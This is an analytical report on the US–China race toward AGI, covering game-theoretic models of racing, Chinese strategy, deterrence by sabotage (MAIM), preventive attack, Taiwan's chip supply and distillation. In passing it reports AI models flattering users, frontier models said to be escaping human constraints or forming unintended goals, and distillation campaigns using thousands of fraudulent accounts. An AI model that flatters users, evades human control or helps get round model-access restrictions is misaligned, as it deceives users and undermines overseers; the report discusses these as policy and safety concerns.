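When c is 10, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 72 rather than 70 if the rival is cautious, and 60 rather than 48 if the rival races. Both states therefore race and get 60 each, although they would have got 70 each if both had been cautious. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to be cautious would not hold because each side would gain by breaking it. When c is 15, a state facing a cautious rival does better to be cautious too. Mutual caution is now stable, but so is mutual racing, so the two governments have a coordination problem.

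A loss of 12 represents a lot of danger. If a disaster would leave both states with nothing, racing alone becomes worse than mutual caution only once haste adds more than about a 15 percent chance of disaster.

Fear of the rival affects the game mainly by lowering B. Abraham and colleagues assume that B is positive, because a follower would also benefit from AGI. A government that expected the winner to dominate it would set B far below zero. If B were −100, the gain from racing would be 0.2 × 200 = 40, and mutual caution would be stable only if c were more than 40. Anything that makes second place safer, such as a secure second-strike capability, therefore weakens the case for racing.

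The further ahead the United States believes it is, the less it has to gain from hurrying. Both states start level in the game, but a state that already had a 90 percent chance of being first could raise it by at most 10 percentage points, which would be worth 6 with the original payoffs.

### When the rival is already racing

If the rival is already racing, a state faces the same expected harm from haste, c, whether or not it joins. Its expected payoff is 58 − c if it stays cautious and 70 − c if it races, so racing is better by 12 whether c is 15 or 15,000. A government could therefore believe that the race was likely to end in catastrophe and still conclude that it should join.

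A government rarely knows what its rival is doing, but in the coordination problem even a suspicion that the rival is racing can be enough to make racing the better choice. Racing is better if the chance that the rival is racing exceeds 1 − 12/c. This threshold is only 20 percent when c is 15, but it rises to 50 percent when c is 24 and 90 percent when c is 120. A government that thinks the dangers are modest may therefore join a race on weak evidence, while one that takes them very seriously should need strong evidence that its rival is racing.

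All this depends on one assumption. The model charges the full cost as soon as one state races, so a second racer does no further harm. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that their results would change if two racers were more dangerous than one. Let d be the extra cost that a second racer adds. Joining the race now brings 70 − c − d, compared with 58 − c for staying cautious, so caution is the better reply whenever d is more than 12. In general, it is better when d exceeds (0.5 − x)(A − B). There are then four possibilities:

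| | A second racer adds less than 12 | A second racer adds more than 12 |
|---|---|---|
| **The first racer costs less than 12** | Both race | One races and the other holds back |
| **The first racer costs more than 12** | Both race or both hold back | Both hold back |

Whether d is large depends on where the danger comes from. Suppose only the first AGI is dangerous, and only if the state that built it was in a hurry. A cautious state facing a racer still has a 30 percent chance of being first, and in that case nobody incurs c. If it races too, the first AGI will be built in a hurry whichever state wins. Caution therefore yields 58 − 0.7c and racing yields 70 − c, so caution is better once c exceeds 40.

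A second state in the race could add to the danger in other ways, such as by leaving the first less time to test its systems. But it may add little if the main danger is that criminals will misuse whatever the hastier state releases. Whether a state must race because its rival is racing therefore depends on what one assumes about the risks.

### Racing over several years

Real governments can change course as they learn more, so Abraham and colleagues also study a version of the game with many rounds. In each round there is some chance that AGI arrives and ends it. Until then, both states earn ordinary returns from AI, and a state that races alone may earn more. The two states can agree to be cautious, with each threatening to race permanently if the other breaks the agreement.

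Suppose a state that races alone earns an extra profit of 0.5 a round, and ordinary returns are otherwise equal. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, the agreement holds whenever c exceeds 0.1 × 12 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.65. Without the threat of retaliation, c would have to exceed 16.5. Retaliation matters so much because a state that cheats gets only a one-round head start but makes a costly race much more likely.

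The agreement weakens as AGI approaches. If the chance of arrival rises to 90 percent a round, c must be more than 10.85 to keep both sides cautious, so a cost of 10, which was enough while AGI was far away, no longer is. The threat is also useless if neither side can tell that the other has started racing. A government that could hide its project for several rounds would get a longer head start.

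### Whether the case for racing defeats itself

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions behind the usual case for racing are reasons to oppose the race. Those assumptions are that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this. The paper accepts both for the sake of argument and derives three dangers from them.

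The first danger is war, since a rival that feared for its nuclear deterrent might attack the leader's project before it was finished. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the leader to avoid this risk. The rival could be unaware of what was at stake, but then there would be no race. The leader could keep the project secret, which would be hard with so many data centres and staff. Or the rival could believe that it might still win, but then the race would be close and the leader would have no spare time for safety.

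A large lead gives the leader time, but it also gives the follower the most reason to attack. This is a good answer to one common argument for speed, that a large lead would let the United States slow down near the end and make its systems safe. Better security doesn't solve the problem, because a follower that can't keep up by stealing the leader's work may resort to force.

The second danger is that people could lose control of AI, because the very fast progress that a decisive advantage requires would also make AI hardest to control. The third is that whoever controlled a superintelligence would have as large an advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreigners. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington group that wants the United States to win, stresses that the American constitution divides power among three branches. Katzke and Futerman doubt that this division would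 restrain a few people who controlled an AI stronger than the armed forces.

They conclude that superintelligence is a trust dilemma, a game with the same structure as the RAND game when c is 15. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a government should hold back unless it is more than 89 percent sure that its rival is racing.

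The numbers are only an illustration, and Katzke and Futerman give another example that leads to the opposite conclusion. If the United States thought it had a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, but a 20 percent chance of disaster from a Chinese one if it held back, a government concerned only with survival would build superintelligence. The argument shows that the race is bad for the two sides together, but not that one side should stop when the other will not.

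The argument also has less force against people who want AGI for economic growth and don't expect it to bring domination. Katzke and Futerman accept this, and say that a country can pursue a general lead in technology without racing to superintelligence. That distinction was easier to make in 2024. The strongest models of late 2026 came from ordinary commercial competition, and a company that keeps improving its coding agents may reach superintelligence even if no government has chosen to race for it.

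### Speed as a source of stability

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, thinks a slow approach to AGI could be more dangerous than a fast one. In her chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, she argues that wars often start because governments misjudge each other's abilities and intentions, and that they are most likely to do so in the long period when everyone expects AGI but nobody knows how close it is. Faster progress would shorten that period. AGI itself might then help governments foresee how a rival would respond to sanctions or a blockade.

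Kreps's argument depends on moderate transparency, in which governments and leading companies can see one another's test results, computing scale and other signs of progress. She admits that this could create its own prisoner's dilemma, since a state that opened up while its rival kept secrets might fall behind. Her optimism is hard to reconcile with the fact that AI companies keep their best evidence private, partly because they are competing. Armstrong and his co-authors also found that information about a close rival could make a race more dangerous, so openness might reduce the risk of war while increasing the pressure to cut corners on safety.

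Her main precedent is the early nuclear age, when uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. But the Korean War and the Cuban crisis came after both superpowers had tested atomic bombs, so the uncertainty continued after the technology arrived. She expected full AGI in 15 to 30 years. If it is much closer, the ambiguous period may be short even if nobody tries to shorten it.

Miles Brundage, who used to advise OpenAI on readiness for AGI, reaches the opposite conclusion in the same volume. He considers speed itself the danger, because competition leads companies to cut corners. In 2023, companies sometimes held new models back for many months, but by 2025 outside experts had between a few days and a few weeks to test them before release. OpenAI also had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each said in their safety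 policies that they might relax their safeguards if others did.

Shorter tests do not prove lower standards, since companies may have become better at testing. Brundage accepts this as part of the explanation, but points out that if it were the whole explanation, they would also have fixed more known flaws before release. His examples are good evidence that competition affects safety, but weaker evidence that rivalry between states does, because the three companies would still be competing with one another if China had no AI industry. An American government that wanted more caution could start with its own companies, although it would still have to decide how much ground to risk losing to China.

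### Whether China is racing

Many people in Washington assume that China is racing for AGI, though Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* questions important parts of this account. According to The Wire China, beating China to AGI was one motive for the Biden administration's controls on chip exports. AI companies also cite the need to beat China when they ask for more power plants, fewer state regulations and access to copyrighted data, all of which would benefit them whether or not China was racing.

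Chinese official policy looks different. Kyle Chan of Brookings told a congressional committee in April 2026 that China's policymakers are not aiming for AGI. *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026) explains that they want to use AI as a general-purpose technology throughout the economy. AEI's *China's AI Strategy* finds the same emphasis in Xi Jinping's remarks to a Politburo study session, which called for combining AI with industry. Chinese developers compete mainly on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical machines, according to Brookings, although the heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba do talk about AGI.

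Other researchers see a much more deliberate pursuit of AGI. The Jamestown Foundation (2025) traces AGI through local government initiatives from 2020 and links it to the national "AI+" plan of August 2025. It says Beijing regards frontier breakthroughs and wide adoption as two pillars that support each other. CSET's *China's Embodied AI* is part of a body of Georgetown University research that found support in Chinese scientific papers for the country's public claim to be working towards general AI.

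Part of the disagreement comes from the Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can also mean "general-purpose AI". Readers of the same document may therefore disagree about whether it describes a plan for AGI or for useful software. An article on the website China-US Focus even says that China's strategic documents do not explicitly use the concept of AGI.

Chinese researchers also disagree about how to reach AGI. American Affairs describes some who expect it to come from robots and self-driving cars that learn in the physical world, and who doubt that larger language models will be enough. Someone counting only data centres could underestimate this effort, although the most influential view in China is still that AI is something like electricity.

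CNAS considers four interpretations of China's approach and concludes that it is a messy mixture of them all. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it is not the guiding aim that it is in Silicon Valley, and may never become one. This seems the best reading of the evidence, though companies may be moving faster than the government. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". The blogger has the impression that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously, but not superintelligence.

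None of this shows what China would do if the United States slowed down. A state can want AGI without racing in the RAND model's sense, which means giving up caution to be first. China could also be going as fast as its chip supply allows, in which case American restraint would not speed it up but would give it time to catch up. China might also give AGI a higher priority because American officials keep describing it as the prize. A panel held by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) cautioned against treating the competition as a simple or symmetric race.

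### What the two governments say about the danger

In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an unusually strong warning about AI. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance") (Qing Yuan 青原, 2026) reports signs that frontier models are already escaping human constraints. It says that AI might develop goals people did not intend during an intelligence explosion, and even threaten human survival. It also warns that AI in military command leaves less time for decisions, so an algorithm's mistake could quickly widen a conflict.

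The essay blames "individual countries" for export controls and exclusive clubs that have damaged trust between the great powers. It proposes starting cooperation in less sensitive areas, such as disaster relief and public health, but does not ask anyone to slow down. A country that is behind has an obvious interest in these proposals. As jacquesthibs notes, some readers may also take the warning as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

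Three days later, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, President Trump was more cheerful about the technology. He called it "almost completely good" with "some bad elements", and promised to oppose "anything to control and stifle SI", according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). SI stands for "super intelligence". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, Trump and Xi had agreed in September to use the term in place of "artificial intelligence". Trump therefore did not necessarily mean AI far beyond human ability.

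After meeting Xi at the November summit, Trump said they would create "joint guardrails". His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). So the two governments are discussing particular dangers while competing over the technology.

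The RAND model assumes that both states see the same risks, but these statements suggest they might not. Suppose Beijing thinks the cost of haste is 15 and Washington thinks it is 10. Washington will race whatever China does. If Beijing knows this, its best reply is to race as well, even though it would have preferred that both be cautious. One government's optimism can be enough to start a race, so the other's public warnings will achieve little unless they change the optimistic government's mind.

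### Two races against rivals that were behind

Governments have misjudged such races before. German chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and Germany had some of the world's best physicists. In August 1939 Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt, in a letter written largely by the physicist Leo Szilard, that a new kind of bomb might be possible. He added that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project mainly because they feared a German bomb.

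Germany was not close to having a bomb. In early 1942 its army concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war and gave up control of the research. German scientists never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. In November 1944 an American intelligence mission captured papers from a German physicist's office in Strasbourg, and the Allies learned how far behind Germany was.

The Allies' fear was reasonable given what they knew in 1939. In the RAND game's terms, they thought Germany was probably racing and that second place would be disastrous. But the project continued after the fear had proved groundless. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos at the end of 1944 because there was no German bomb to deter, and almost none of his colleagues followed him. The United States tested its first bomb ten weeks after Germany surrendered, then used two against Japan. By then the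 project had a large workforce, new military purposes and leaders who wanted results.

The second case began in October 1957, when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Many Americans concluded that the Soviet Union would soon have far more long-range missiles than the United States. Later that year, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets could have as many as 500 by the early 1960s, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that Soviet factories were producing missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

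The gap was in America's favour. By September 1961, satellite photographs had helped intelligence agencies cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25, and the true number was probably about four. The United States still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba in 1962 partly to make up for this disadvantage, and by about 1970 the Soviet Union had more intercontinental missiles than the United States. The American build-up, a response to a Soviet lead that did not exist, was one of several reasons the Soviet Union expanded its own force.

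Both cases resemble the present in some ways. The countries that were behind were secretive, and the people who gave the warnings sometimes stood to gain from them. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles, gave the highest estimates of the Soviet force, much as AI companies now warn about China while asking for power plants. Khrushchev's boasts also made the problem worse. A Chinese company that exaggerates its progress to attract investors could have a similar effect in Washington.

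Governments can also underestimate a rival. The first Soviet atomic bomb came years earlier than the United States expected, so the cases of Germany and the missile gap don't show that a feared rival is usually behind. The United States eventually used satellites to correct its missile estimates because launchers are large and stay in one place, but satellites could not show whether an AI company had shortened its safety tests or found a better algorithm.

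## Sabotage and preventive attack by the state that is behind

A government that expects to lose the race can also try to slow the leader down. It might secretly sabotage the leader's AI projects, bomb its data centres, or start a war while it still has a chance of winning. These would all be preventive attacks, which aim to stop a rival from becoming stronger. A pre-emptive attack, by contrast, is a first strike against an enemy that seems about to attack. Israel's attack on Egyptian airfields in June 1967 is the usual example of pre-emption, although historians disagree about whether Egypt was about to attack. Israel's bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 was preventive, because Iraq was still years away from a bomb. Writers on AI often blur the two. Katzke and Futerman, for example, call an attack on an unfinished AI project "preemptive".

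### Why a state might prefer war now to weakness later

The political scientist Dale Copeland argued in *The Origins of Major War* (2000) that great powers tend to start major wars when they are still strong but expect a deep and lasting decline. German leaders in 1914, for instance, feared that Russia would be too strong to fight within a few years. If Copeland is right, a follower is most dangerous while its forces are still a match for the leader's and AGI has not yet changed the balance of power.

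War is so destructive that both sides would normally be better off with a bargain. James Fearon explained in 1995 why rational states might still fail to reach one, and *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies his explanation to AI. One reason is that each side has private information about its strength and a motive to misrepresent it. Another, which matters more here, is that a rising state cannot make a binding promise not to exploit its strength later.

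Suppose two rivals are dividing something worth 100, and each would lose 15 by fighting a war. The follower has an even chance of winning today, so war is worth 50 − 15 = 35 to it. Once the leader has AGI, the follower's chance falls to 10 percent and war is worth 10 − 15 = −5, so the leader can take everything without a fight. Both would do better under a lasting deal that gave the follower 40 and the leader 60 than by fighting today. But the leader would have no reason to honour the deal once the follower could no longer fight, so the follower may choose to attack now, while war is still worth 35 to it.

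Nuclear weapons change this result. If war cost each side 90, fighting now would be worth −40, and the follower would do better to submit. A follower that fears subjugation therefore has a strong motive to look for an attack that would stop the leader's AGI without starting a nuclear war.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that states could keep the peace by threatening such attacks. They call the idea mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither superpower can attack without suffering devastating retaliation. Under MAIM, a state that tried to dominate others through AI would expect its rivals to disable the project before it was finished. The rivals would have reason to act because the state could dominate them if it succeeded and would endanger everyone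 if it lost control of the AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think the superpowers are already in this position because AI projects are so easy to spy on and sabotage. They say rivals could start with espionage and move up through covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and strikes on data centres to wider hostilities, but they think physical strikes would probably be unnecessary. They want governments to agree in advance on what each step means, build data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that rivals can tell a bid for dominance from an ordinary commercial service. They also want states not to fortify their data centres, following the model of the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences so that both superpowers stayed vulnerable.

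For the threat to work, the follower must detect the bid in time, know when it has become dangerous enough to justify an attack, be able to stop it, and keep the conflict from growing into a war worse than losing the race. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, argue that AI lacks most of the features that make nuclear deterrence reliable. Dan Hendrycks answered several critics in a later essay, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. The main points of disagreement are:

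| What nuclear deterrence relies on | Wildeford and Delaney on AI | Hendrycks and Khoja's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Launching a missile crosses an unmistakable line | AI improves gradually | Fully automated AI research is a usable line, and vague lines can also deter |
| An attack is easy to see coming | Rivals may miss a project or misjudge its power | Most AI companies have lax security, so states can spy on them |
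| The victim knows who attacked | Attackers could disguise their work | The risk of sabotage deters even if nobody can identify the saboteur |
| Retaliation is almost certain to succeed | Sabotage might fail, and the owner could rebuild | Protecting a project takes time and money away from research |
| Both sides understand the rules | Few governments think this way yet | Governments will adapt, as they did to nuclear weapons |

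Hendrycks and Khoja have a point about attribution, since sabotage can ruin a project even if nobody knows who did it. But anonymity also makes the threat more dangerous, because the United States might retaliate against China for sabotage carried out by Russia.

### Seeing the bid and knowing when to act

A bid for dominance could be hard to detect, since outsiders could see little of Anthropic's recent acceleration. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues more generally that reliable observation is harder than MAIM assumes. Hendrycks and his co-authors hope that the threat of sabotage would persuade states to accept inspections. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objects that this is circular. The state that is behind needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat, but the leader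 will accept them only if it already believes the threat. The state that is behind could avoid this problem by making a threat unrelated to AI, but that would be closer to blackmail.

Even with good information, the follower would have to decide when to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest drawing the line at fully automated AI research, in which large numbers of AI systems design their successors without human help. Critics reply that a leader could approach this line in steps too small to justify a war. Events in 2026 support the critics, since the success rate of OpenAI's agents on research tasks rose a great deal between March and October, but no month stands out as the moment for a rival to act.

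Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a deterrent can be vague. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on the country's infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said how destructive it would have to be, and no cyberattack has taken down the national power grid. The example is a fair reply to the demand for a precise line, but everyone would notice if the grid failed, while a follower watching an AI project would be unsure both where the line was and whether the leader had crossed it.

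MIRI would put the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in large data centres. Governments could monitor these more easily. But companies in both countries already build large data centres for commercial reasons, so this line would require both governments to restrict a major industry before they had proof of danger.

If automated research produced superintelligence within days or weeks, the follower would have no time to respond, but Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give it months or years. If progress were slow enough for the follower to keep up, the leader would never gain a dominating advantage and the follower would have no reason to attack. Together with MIRI's objection, this means that threatening an attack makes sense only at speeds in between.

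### How much delay an attack buys

The best-known attacks on a rival's technology were against nuclear programmes. In June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that Israel thought Iraq would use to make plutonium for bombs. Iraq was at war with Iran and could not retaliate. Iraq still had no bomb when the Gulf War ended its programme ten years later.

It is unclear how much of that decade's delay the raid caused. The reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium, and international inspectors and French technicians would have been watching it. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded in 2011 that Iraq had been drifting towards a weapons capability without a firm programme, and that the raid led Saddam Hussein to start one in secret. By 1991, Iraq was much closer to a bomb than foreign governments had realised.

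The Stuxnet attack on Iran's centrifuges in 2009 and 2010 was less violent and probably bought less time. MIRI estimates that Stuxnet damaged about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have hit. Iran replaced them and enriched more uranium in 2010 than in 2009. Estimates of the delay range from almost nothing to about two years.

Delaying a rival's AI project by even a year would matter a great deal, because the United States leads China by only months. A state six months behind would catch up if it stopped the leader for six months and kept working itself. Critics who say that sabotage merely delays a project therefore underrate it.

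The leader would probably strike back, though. If both sides stopped for six months, the gap between them would be the same afterwards. If mutual sabotage halved both sides' speed, the follower would need twelve months instead of six to reach the leader's present level. Abecassis has seen something like this in tabletop exercises, where the American and Chinese teams often sabotage each other's projects but never halt them.

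Attacks on AI could cause a longer delay than attacks on nuclear plants, because a large data centre can take years to build and its chips are scarce. But the delay could also be shorter, because the leader has many data centres and can keep copies of its models in several places. After covert sabotage, developers could return to the last good version and lose only the work done since. Michael Mazarr, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller of RAND argued in 2025 that neither superpower could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

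An attack could also push American AI development into secrecy, as the strike on Osirak did with Iraq's nuclear programme. American AI development is mostly commercial, and outside researchers can test many of the results. If China attacked it, Washington might take over the leading companies, hide their work and pursue superintelligence for military reasons. China would then face a hostile secret programme instead of a visible commercial one. Hardening the data centres would be slow, though, since Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one.

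### Why the threat might not stop anyone

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr also doubt that the threat of sabotage would persuade the leading state to hold back. A state that stops its project loses it for certain, but one that continues loses it only if the attack works. If the prize is world domination and the likely penalty is a delay, continuing looks better. To make stopping more attractive, the state that is behind would have to threaten something worse than losing the project, such as an attack on the leading state's economy or armed forces.

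Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can help even if the leader continues. The leader might avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack, or divert money from research to protection. They also expect the threat to make both sides more willing to accept a verified agreement. Such an agreement would give the leader more reason to stop, because its rival would promise restraint in return. But most of the benefit would then come from the agreement.

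### Keeping an attack limited

A follower can choose a mild attack that causes little delay or a severe one that might start a war. Wildeford and Delaney point out that in 2018 the American government said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China might therefore risk nuclear war by launching a severe cyberattack on American AI projects, even if it fired no missiles. If Chinese leaders believed that, American nuclear weapons would protect those projects as they protect American cities.

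Katzke and Futerman think a follower might risk an attack anyway. It could reason that the leader also wants to avoid nuclear war and would answer a limited attack with a limited response. This makes cyberattacks and conventional strikes dangerous, because they are more tempting than an attack that would certainly lead to catastrophe.

Hendrycks and Khoja want rivals to escalate gradually, so that each step warns the leader and gives it a chance to negotiate. Some Cold War crises worked this way. But a warning also gives the leader time to protect its project or finish it, so a rival that thought it had only weeks to act might skip the early steps.

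*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by Mazarr and his colleagues, objects mainly that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. Mutual assured destruction has been fairly stable because neither side could gain by striking first. Under MAIM, states would deliberately leave their AI projects exposed, so whoever struck first would gain. Mazarr and his colleagues feared the result would be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

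Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the race causes this instability, and that MAIM only tries to manage it. They are right that a frightened government could attack even without a written doctrine. But a state can choose whether to leave its data centres exposed, and their advice to leave them exposed would make a first strike easier.

### When leaders would choose to attack

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper, Burdette and Demelash (2025) consider four influences on a state's decision to attack preventively: the expected shift in power, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose, and whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable. They conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms.

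As a rough illustration, suppose the state that is behind thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the leader's AGI will bring a decisive advantage, a 50 percent chance that the leader would then use it to subjugate others, and a 40 percent chance that an attack would prevent this. Attacking would reduce the risk of subjugation by 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 10 percentage points. If nuclear war would be as bad as subjugation, the attack is worthwhile only if it adds less than 10 percentage points to the risk of nuclear war. With the same chance of a successful attack, that limit would be 40 points for a government certain of both the advantage and the subjugation, and 1.6 points for one that gave each a 20 percent chance.

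The decision therefore depends heavily on what leaders believe about AGI. In his newsletter *Import AI 430*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) quotes a later version of the RAND paper, which finds the risk highest if leaders expect "explosive growth and decisive military advantages", rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, a state that is behind has time to catch up and much less reason to attack. Clark sees a problem for people who advise governments, because convincing leaders that AGI will be immensely powerful might make them more willing to start a war over it.

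Rendall and colleagues give further reasons to expect restraint. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over an activity that looks harmless. Iraq and Iran had no nuclear weapons when other countries attacked their programmes. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and Rendall and colleagues think a government might take that risk again if a rival's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion. Chinese officials can now read about such an explosion in the November 2026 essay in *Qiushi*, their party's theory journal.

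Burdette and Demelash also find that states are more likely to go to war to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. This fits Copeland's theory, since a leader about to lose its monopoly is also a strong state facing decline. A state with AGI would know what the technology could do and might have better means of sabotage than its rival. The state that is behind would have to act earlier, knowing less about what it was preventing.

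The history of China's nuclear programme is also somewhat reassuring about how leaders behave. American officials considered attacking the programme in 1963 and 1964, and even sounded out Moscow about joint action, but did not attack, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. American leaders held back even though China was far weaker than the United States and did not yet have nuclear weapons. However, they did not expect the bomb to give China world domination.

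In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney is less confident of restraint. He assumes that the United States is ahead and gives a 70 percent chance that China expects an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60 percent chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months, and if it did, a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying the three gives about a 25 percent chance of the outcome that MAIM predicts. The same estimates imply a 17 percent chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks and the United States does not back down.

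These figures are personal judgements. They do not flatly contradict the RAND finding, because Delaney counts cyberattacks and covert sabotage, which states already use against each other, as well as open military strikes. Secret interference with a rival's AI projects seems much more likely than an open war to stop them.

The attacker might also be a state other than the two leaders. Delaney suggests that Russia has more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because Russia has little hope of competing. Hendrycks and Khoja add that Russia might prefer a preventive war if it could neither disrupt its rivals' projects nor steal their best models.

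Researchers at RAND want to make preventive attacks less attractive by making them less effective. Burdette and Demelash recommend spreading computing power over many protected sites with spare capacity. Mazarr would add mutual promises not to attack. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) puts avoiding disaster on the way to AGI ahead of winning the race. Protecting computing power in this way is nearly the opposite of MAIM's advice to leave data centres exposed. Protection makes an attack by the follower less likely to succeed, but the follower might see it as preparation for a bid for dominance and attack before the work is finished. Protection is therefore safest if it comes before either side thinks AGI is close.

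### Why Taiwan is the likeliest flashpoint

A war over AI would most likely begin in Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. China claims the island as its territory, and the United States sells it weapons and might defend it. Both countries' armed forces have planned for a war over Taiwan for decades, so neither government would need a new reason to fight. Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into war.

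A Chinese government that expected AGI to make American forces much stronger might act against Taiwan before that happened. It could also cut off the supply of Taiwanese chips with a blockade, without touching American soil, and describe the blockade as an internal Chinese matter. American companies would at first lose more of the best chips than Chinese companies would, because export controls already limit what Chinese companies can buy. Delaney adds that once the two countries were fighting over Taiwan, attacks on data centres in the United States would seem less outlandish.

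Chips already in data centres would keep running AI systems during the fighting, and the United States has far more of them than China. A halt in deliveries of new chips would preserve much of that lead while slowing the growth of everyone's computing power. If new chips had been doubling the world's computing power every year, a one-year halt would leave it at half the level it would otherwise have reached, and a two-year halt would leave it at a quarter.

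China would probably gain little from seizing Taiwan's chip factories. They depend on Taiwanese engineers and on foreign equipment, materials and software, and fighting or deliberate sabotage could put them out of action. China makes some AI chips on the mainland, and these would become more valuable in a long war. But its AI companies still use Taiwanese chips, and its factories need ordinary Taiwanese chips for many other products. American companies could get some chips from newer factories in the United States, though not nearly enough to replace Taiwan's.

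An attack on the chip supply would slow the leading state most if it came years before AGI, when that state still had most of its data centres to build. But that is also when Chinese leaders would have the weakest evidence that AGI was coming. By the time the evidence was strong, the leading state might already have enough chips to build AGI. Anthropic's progress sped up without faster growth in computing power, so a blockade in the last months of a race might come too late to stop AGI and still start a war between nuclear powers.

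## How a state that is behind could catch up, hold out or bargain

A follower that decides not to attack can accept that its rival has AGI. Great powers have accepted a loss of power before. Britain let the United States overtake it in the twentieth century, and Soviet leaders let eastern Europe go in 1989 without a major war. But the United States was Britain's ally, and the Soviet Union kept its nuclear weapons. Acceptance is a reasonable choice if the leader wants little from the follower or could not take what it wants by force.

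The follower can also apply economic pressure if it controls something the leader needs and cannot quickly replace. China did this in October 2025, when its limits on rare earth exports helped bring about a trade truce with Washington within weeks. If the United States were behind, it could withhold chips or access to the dollar. Such pressure works better for winning concessions than for stopping a rival that already has AGI, because its existing data centres would keep running.

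Most governments would want more security than this. They could try to get AGI too, protect their countries without it, or negotiate limits on how the leading state uses it.

### Buying, reading and copying

Buying access is the easiest way to benefit from AGI, but the leader must be willing to sell. The leader could also watch how customers used the model and cut them off. OpenAI blocked developers in China from its models in 2024, and Anthropic barred Chinese-owned companies in 2025. A follower might run part of its economy on a rival's AGI, but it could hardly rely on that AGI to defend itself against that rival.

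Published research and open-weight models are harder to take away. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models. If a Chinese company developed AGI and released the weights, the United States could download it the same day. But companies publish weights to win users, and a government that saw AGI as a military asset could forbid the release.

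Distillation lets a follower learn from a model whose owner publishes nothing. The follower sends the model many questions, saves the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. It never sees the weights, but it gets the results of work that took the leader a great deal of trial and error.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of doing this by sending its Claude models over 16 million prompts through more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June it accused Alibaba of a larger campaign. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in China's state-run *Global Times*, quotes a Chinese expert who replied that the whole industry uses distillation and that Anthropic wants to "kick away the ladder".

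Distillation is cheap. If each of the 16 million answers had been 2,000 tokens (word fragments) long, they would have cost $800,000 in total at $25 per million tokens. That is a tiny fraction of the cost of developing a frontier model, although the copier still needs chips to train on the answers.

The accusations have become more official. The National Security Agency and other American agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation in an advisory on September 8, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*. Ruberry (2026) reports in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* that OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation later that month. But EconoTimes points out that none of these disclosures measures how much Chinese AI depends on distillation.

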